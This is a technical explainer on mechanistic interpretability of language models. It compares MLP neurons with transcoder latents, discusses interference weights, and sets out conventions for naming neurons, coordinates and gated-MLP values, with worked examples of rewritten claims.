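$$(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x) = \tfrac14\Big[\big((w_{\text{gate}}+w_{\text{in}})\cdot x\big)^2 - \big((w_{\text{gate}}-w_{\text{in}})\cdot x\big)^2\Big]$$

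Large positive values therefore correspond to the direction $w_{\text{gate}}+w_{\text{in}}$, and large negative values to $w_{\text{gate}}-w_{\text{in}}$. This gives each half of the neuron a single reading direction to compare with a transcoder's.

In 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, many latents had reading and writing vectors close to those of a single neuron. In late layers, these "neuron features" accounted for around half of all latent activations, although they were a much smaller share of the latents. For Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, their share of late-layer activations ranged from 58% to 83%.

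The neuron features were also the most reliable latents. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer with different random seeds. When each transcoder had about 32,000 latents, 78% of the latents that appeared in both runs were neuron features. With a million latents, the share was 48%, and only about 22,000 latents appeared in both runs. For comparison, the layer has 20,480 units, counting both signs of each neuron.

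They also compared how the MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes in their input. The similarity was about 0.3 with either all latents or neuron features alone, and 0.05 with only the other latents. Even 0.3 is low, so transcoders that predict outputs well can still compute them differently from the MLP.

Some latents in earlier work on learned units also matched neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, seven of eight latents that track the number of characters in a line followed the activity of a single neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found the curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku through the same kind of latent.

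Other results favour transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases. The phrase appeared in 76% of the texts that most strongly activated the best transcoder latent, but in almost none of those that most strongly activated the best neuron. A neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a latent's, but its weaker ones were more mixed. The Russian word for "red" activated three neurons that each respond to several things, while the transcoder combined neurons into cleaner latents for "red".

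Keeping only the largest neuron values badly damaged the model's predictions. Also adding a trained linear map to the layer's output brought them closer to the original predictions than transcoders did, although transcoders still reconstructed the MLP outputs better. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the model's behaviour.

On present evidence, neurons are a strong starting point for tracing a computation, especially in later layers, and learned units help most with specific concepts that no single neuron represents. This may not hold for every model, because the 13 transcoders all belong to models without mixture-of-experts layers and the study of cross-layer transcoders was only preliminary. Whether the units are neurons or learned, both approaches use units that have an activation function and treat the residual stream as the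 connection between them.

### Interference weights

The model can't set each virtual weight independently, whether the units are neurons or learned. Two MLP layers in GPT-2 small have about 9.4 million virtual weights between their neurons, but all of these connections pass through the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. Some virtual weights are therefore by-products of others.

The three features at 120 degrees to one another in a plane give a simple example. If one layer writes each feature along its own direction and a later layer reads along the same three directions, the virtual weights are

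$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The model may need only the connections from each of the three features to itself, but a two-dimensional stream cannot provide these without also connecting different features. Rotating the stream would not remove the extra connections, because the virtual weights would stay the same.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such by-products in a trained model. They define **interference weights** as virtual weights that connect interpretable parts but are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Their transformer has one layer, no normalisation, 256 residual stream coordinates and 2.9 million parameters. There are about 331 million virtual weights between its tokens, positions, transcoder latents and logits.

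The largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" to any logit is the one to "utions", yet "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Other paths lower the score of "utions" so much that this weight has little effect, and what effect it has makes the predictions worse. A researcher reading only the weight might wrongly conclude that the model had learned this continuation.

To separate useful weights from interference, Turner and colleagues measured each weight's effectiveness (how much it changes the model's predictions) and helpfulness (how much the loss rises without it). Helpful and harmful weights occurred at all sizes. The most effective weights were nearly always helpful, but moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful.

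The largest weights were sometimes a good guide. For a latent that responds to Chinese text, they pointed to suitable next tokens, but for one that responds to the ends of French words, they pointed to Arabic script. For a third latent, which responds to line breaks in code, the largest positive weights come from token positions. These weights are misleading because a second path through the attention heads almost cancels the differences between positions.

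Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But the remaining 15% are still about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better way of choosing which weights to remove would help much, and think looking for better units is more promising.

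Attribution graphs reduce the problem by covering one prompt at a time. A latent with a value of zero has no outgoing edges, however large its virtual weights, so a connection between two latents that are never active together does not appear. To describe connections across prompts, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of how strongly its two latents are active together. For a latent that promotes the names of games, this removed many unrelated connections from the top of the ranking. It also moved some connections with tiny virtual weights to the top, so the ranking depended heavily on which latents tend to occur together in text.

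## Naming the units, and reading papers that name them differently

Many language researchers call any entry of any vector in a network a neuron, which is why earlier circuit studies could use coordinates of MLP outputs as their "neuron" baseline. Others reserve the word for the entries of an MLP layer's hidden vector after the activation function. Both definitions are current, so readers have to check which one a paper uses.

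### The broad use

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues wanted to study language networks one unit at a time, as vision researchers had long done with image networks. They defined neurons as "dimensions in the latent representation". They studied translation and language models that were LSTMs, a recurrent design that reads text one word at a time, and left transformers for future work.

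The definition suited LSTMs well. An LSTM's state is

$$h = o \odot \tanh(c)$$

where $c$ is a memory vector and $o$ holds a separate gate for each entry. The function tanh also acts on each entry separately, so one cannot mix two entries and undo the mixing later. The entries of an LSTM's state are therefore computing units, as MLP neurons are. In a transformer, the same definition also covers vectors whose axes are arbitrary.

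*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* shows the move to transformers, comparing a recurrent model with three transformers. A footnote defines a neuron as "one dimension in a high-dimensional representation", even if a whole transformer block computed that representation. By this definition, BERT has 9,984 neurons, with 768 from its embedding and 768 from the output of each of its 12 layers. This count excludes the 36,864 neurons in BERT's MLP layers, which are neurons in the strict sense.

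*Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) defines a neuron broadly, as "the output of a single dimension from any neural network component". By this definition, a BERT layer has 768 neurons and an attention head has 64. The survey compares Antverg and Belinkov's work on layer outputs with a 2021 study by Dai and colleagues, who searched for factual knowledge in MLP layers, and it treats both as methods for analysing neurons.

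de Varda and colleagues still used the word this way in 2026. They describe a model's stored axes as having one axis per "neuron", and they write of "residual stream neurons". A careful reader can tell what they measured, because their methods section specifies the residual stream after each transformer block and their discussion contrasts it with MLP neurons.

### The strict use

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained classifiers to detect more than 100 features in Pythia models, each using only a few neurons, sometimes just one. They took the neurons from the MLP layers, "immediately after the elementwise nonlinearity", because the activations there form a privileged basis. They did not expect the residual stream to have a privileged basis, except through quirks of optimisation.

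*Emergent Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) defines neurons as "individual entries in the hidden activation vector", where the vector is given by $\phi(W_{\text{in}}x+b_{\text{in}})$. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of definition for both language and vision models.

### Which use is better

The broad use of "neuron" has a long history, and it gives researchers one word for very different networks. The 12 models in de Varda and colleagues' study include Mamba models, whose blocks have no separate MLP layer, so a study limited to MLP neurons would have had to leave them out. The broad use doesn't make a paper's results less correct as long as the paper defines the word, as the ones above do.

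However, even after a paper defines "neuron", readers still bring other expectations to the word, such as that a neuron has an activation function. Sajjad and colleagues mention that when a network uses ReLU, researchers can skip "dead" neurons, whose value is zero. This makes sense for an MLP neuron, which adds nothing to the stream when its value is zero. But a zero in a stream coordinate has no such meaning, because a rotated copy of the model would store some other number there.

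Readers may also expect neurons to be selective. Dravid and colleagues looked for pairs of MLP neurons, each from a separately trained model, that were each other's closest match. The number of matches grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so a model with 50 times as many neurons has only about 7 to 15 times as many matches. The matched neurons became more selective as models grew. This finding is about units with an activation function, and it gives no reason to expect the same of stream coordinates.

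Definitions also tend to get lost when one paper cites another. De Varda and colleagues' introduction lists evidence that "individual neurons" specialise, citing both Gurnee and colleagues' work on MLP neurons and Antverg and Belinkov's work on layer outputs. The list is accurate under the broad definition, but someone who reads only the list could take results about MLP neurons as support for interpreting stream coordinates.

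The strict use of "neuron" is better for new work. "Coordinate" can replace "neuron" wherever it is used in the broad sense, including for Mamba and LSTMs, without implying anything about activation functions or selectivity.

### The value of a gated neuron

Even under the strict use, "the neuron's activation" can mean different numbers in a gated MLP layer. Suppose that at some token, the normalised stream has a dot product of 2 with a neuron's gate vector and −3 with its other reading vector. The layer then computes four numbers for this neuron. The table gives their names in *Prox* and in the documentation for the `transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.gated_mlp` module of TransformerLens, a software library for reading and changing a model's internal values.

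| Number | Example | Name in *Prox* | Name in TransformerLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x$ | 2 | None | `hook_pre` |
| $\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)$ | 1.76 | Gated nonlinear activation | None; apply Swish to `hook_pre` |
| $w_{\text{in}}\cdot x$ | −3 | Up-branch activation | `hook_pre_linear` |
| The product of the two numbers above | −5.28 | Intermediate SwiGLU state | `hook_post` |

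Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, acknowledge that "neuron" can refer to any entry of any activation vector, but they use it to mean the product, as do Gerstner and Schütze. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, use it to mean the output of Swish. For the example neuron, Chen and colleagues would record −5.28, and Tang and colleagues would record 1.76.

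The product is the better candidate for the neuron's value because it determines how much of the writing vector the neuron adds to the stream. If $w_{\text{in}}\cdot x$ is zero, the neuron adds nothing, whatever the gate's value. The choice also affects interventions. Setting the Swish output to 5 makes the example neuron add −15 times its writing vector when $w_{\text{in}}\cdot x$ is −3, but +15 times that vector when $w_{\text{in}}\cdot x$ is 3. Setting the product to 5 makes it add 5 times the vector in both contexts.

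One advantage of the Swish output is that it stays at 1.76 if one rescales $w_{\text{in}}$ by −2 and the writing vector to compensate, while the product changes to 10.56. A paper that reports the product should therefore also report what the writing vector promotes.

The clearest names are the neuron's value for the product, its gate value for the Swish output and its linear value for $w_{\text{in}}\cdot x$. Phrases such as "post-nonlinearity" could mean either the gate value or the product, so a paper on gated models needs to give a formula.

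### Names for everything else

Arora and colleagues give the four main vectors separate names and symbols: MLP activations, MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream. A single entry can be clearly named by adding "coordinate" to the vector's name, as in "MLP output coordinate" or "query coordinate". Only the entries of MLP activations need the word "neuron". Arora and colleagues also use "neuron basis" for all four vectors, to contrast the stored axes with SAE latents. The term "stored axes" would avoid suggesting that the residual stream has neurons.

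Several other words have more than one meaning:

- **Dimension** can mean the size of a space or one entry of a vector. It is safest to use it only for size, as in "a stream with 768 dimensions".
- **Channel** means a coordinate of the running total in work on ResNets and OpenAI's sparse transformers, but an MLP neuron in *Prox*. Elhage and colleagues' "communication channel" is the whole stream.
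- **Unit** is a useful general word for anything a researcher analyses singly, as long as the text also says which kind. Fernando and Guitchounts use it for stream coordinates.
- **Feature** should mean a property of the input. Gurnee and colleagues use it this way in their 2023 paper, although they note that the field has no agreed definition. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* uses "feature" and "neuron" interchangeably, and many papers call SAE latents features.
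- **Latent** should mean an entry of the code that an SAE or transcoder learns. In older papers, a "latent representation" can be any internal vector.

The table below combines these names with the evidence a researcher needs before giving a single unit a meaning.

| Object | Recommended name | Computing unit? | Evidence needed before interpreting it singly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry of the stream in a standard transformer | Residual stream coordinate | No | A better result than the best coordinates after random rotations, and an intervention |
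| Entry of the stream in a weight-sparse transformer | Residual channel | Partly; the axes matter, but other parts do most of the computing | Its few connections, and an intervention in the full model |
| Entry of an MLP hidden vector after the activation function | Neuron | Yes | Its behaviour at weak as well as strong values, a comparison with other neurons, and an intervention |
| One factor of a gated neuron | Gate value or linear value | Part of one | The other factor, and the evidence for a neuron |
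| Entry of what an MLP or attention layer writes | MLP output or attention output coordinate | No | The same as for a stream coordinate |
| Entry of a query or key | Query or key coordinate | No; rotary positions fix pairs of entries | A comparison with other axes that give the same dot products |
| Entry of a value vector, or of a head's output before $W_O$ | Value coordinate | No | A comparison with random axes for the same head |
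| A whole attention head | Head | Yes | Its attention pattern, what it writes, and an intervention |
| A mixture of stream coordinates | Direction | No | A comparison with random directions, and an intervention |
| Entry of an SAE or transcoder code | Latent | Of the SAE or transcoder, not of the model | A match in a second training run, and an intervention in the original model |

### Working out which vector a paper uses

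The surest guide is the last operation before the numbers that a paper calls neurons. Gurnee and colleagues' 2023 paper has the formula

$$a^{(\ell)} = \sigma\big(W_{fc}\,\gamma(h^{(\ell-1)}) + b_{fc}\big)$$

where $\gamma$ is the normalisation and $\sigma$ the activation function. Since $\sigma$ comes last, the entries of $a^{(\ell)}$ are neurons in the strict sense. If the last operation is a multiplication by a matrix called $W_{\text{out}}$, $W_{\text{down}}$ or $W_{\text{proj}}$, the entries are MLP output coordinates. If it is the addition of a layer's output to an earlier total, they are stream coordinates.

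Papers use the same letter for different things. The letter $h$ stands for the residual stream in the papers by Gurnee, Chen and Tang and their colleagues, for the MLP neurons in Arora and colleagues' paper, and for the gate values in *Prox*. The word "hidden" is also ambiguous. Gurnee and colleagues use "hidden state" as another name for the residual stream, while Liu and colleagues' "hidden activation vector" belongs to the MLP layer.

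If a paper has no formula, you can often tell which unit it means from the length of the vector. Papers usually write $d_{\text{model}}$ for the width of the stream and $d_{\text{mlp}}$, $d_{\text{ff}}$ or $d_{\text{ffn}}$ for the number of neurons in a layer. A "neuron 1,512" in GPT-2 small cannot be a stream coordinate, because the stream has only 768, but it could be one of the 3,072 neurons in an MLP layer.

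You can also use totals and percentages to tell which units a paper counts as neurons. Chen and colleagues report that 20,000 neurons are about 5.7% of those in Llama 2 7B. That matches the model's total of 352,256 MLP neurons, with 11,008 in each of 32 layers. If they had counted the 4,096 residual stream coordinates after each layer, the share would have been about 15%.

Published code can also show where the numbers come from. Many researchers load models with Hugging Face's Transformers library, which can return a list called `hidden_states`. According to the *Transformers documentation*, the list holds the output of the embedding and of every layer, each with a length of `hidden_size`. These outputs are stream vectors, and for BERT they contain the 9,984 numbers counted above.

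In TransformerLens, a hook is a named point in the model where a researcher's code can read or replace a vector. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* gives an older and a newer style of name:

| Older name | Newer name | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` | `blocks.5.hook_out` | The residual stream after block 5 |
| `blocks.5.attn.hook_q` | `blocks.5.attn.q.hook_out` | The queries in block 5 |

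The newer names both end in `hook_out`, so you need the whole name to identify the vector. Block numbers start at 0, so block 5 is the sixth layer.

For gated MLP layers in the newer system, the hooks for the numbers inside the layer work only in a compatibility mode with processed weights. Without that mode, researchers can reach only the layer's input and output. Someone who wanted neuron activations but recorded the output would get MLP output coordinates instead.

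### Three claims rewritten

A claim about a single unit is easiest to check when the writer names the vector, a control and an intervention. Chen and colleagues do this for a group of neurons. They ranked neurons by how much their values differed between a model with safety training and the same model before that training. They then copied the top 20,000 neurons' values from the safety-trained model into the earlier one as it wrote its answers. This recovered over 90% of the safety-trained model's safety performance, while copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons from each layer had no effect.

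**"Neuron 1,512 of the hidden state encodes plurality."** "Hidden state" suggests the residual stream, so the control is a random rotation. With invented numbers, a complete version would be:

> In new sentences, coordinate 1,512 of the residual stream after layer 12, recorded at the subject noun, had a correlation of 0.55 with whether the noun was plural. The best coordinates in 20 random rotations of the same vectors reached 0.40 to 0.44. Moving coordinate 1,512 from its average for singular nouns to its average for plural nouns changed the verb in 9% of sentences. The same intervention on the best rotated coordinates changed it in 2% to 4%.

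If the rotated coordinates had done equally well, the claim should be about a direction: "A linear probe can read plurality from the residual stream after layer 12."

**"Neuron 10.24 is a legal neuron."** Liu and colleagues number neurons by layer and position, so 10.24 would be neuron 24 in layer 10. The activation function fixes the axes here, so the natural comparison is with other neurons instead of rotated ones. For a gated model, again with invented numbers, one could write:

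> In the MLP of layer 10, the value of neuron 24 (gate value times linear value) is below −2 at 60% of tokens in contracts and 0.5% of tokens in other text. Fixing the neuron at its average raises the loss by 0.02 nats on contracts and by less than 0.001 nats on other text. Doing the same to each of 100 other neurons in the layer always raised the loss on contracts by less than 0.002 nats.

Liu and colleagues use this intervention on neurons in the last MLP layer. If $n_i$ is the neuron's value, $\bar{n}_i$ its average and $w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}$ its writing vector, the stream becomes

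$$\tilde{x} = x + (\bar{n}_i - n_i)\,w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}$$

In an earlier layer, the stream changes in the same way at that point, but the later layers then have to run again because they may respond to the change. The corresponding intervention on stream coordinate $k$ is

$$\tilde{x} = x + (\bar{x}_k - x_k)\,e_k$$

where $e_k$ is the stored axis, a vector with a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere. Rotating the model changes this experiment but not the one on the neuron, because the writing vector rotates with the stream and $e_k$ does not.

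**"BERT needs only 4% of its neurons to recognise parts of speech."** A reader might sum up one result in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* this way. A more exact version, with the real numbers, is:

A linear classifier trained on 400 of the 9,984 coordinates of BERT's embedding and layer outputs labels parts of speech with 95.86% accuracy, compared with 96.04% for one that uses all of them.

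The rewritten claim covers what the classifier needs, not what BERT uses. The researchers also tested their ranking by setting coordinates to zero. Accuracy was 90.16% when they kept the top fifth and 28.45% when they kept a random fifth. But they changed only the classifier's input, and BERT ran as usual. They would need an intervention like Antverg and Belinkov's to show that BERT uses these coordinates, and a random rotation of each layer's vectors to show that the stored axes matter.

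Tang and colleagues' experiments show that a model can predict a neuron's value accurately without using that value. They trained language models to report the value of one of their own neurons, and on ordinary text the reports closely matched the true values. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value while the model ran, reports about neurons in late layers were no better than chance unless the token was near the end of the input. The models had learned to infer the value from other signals that usually vary with it.
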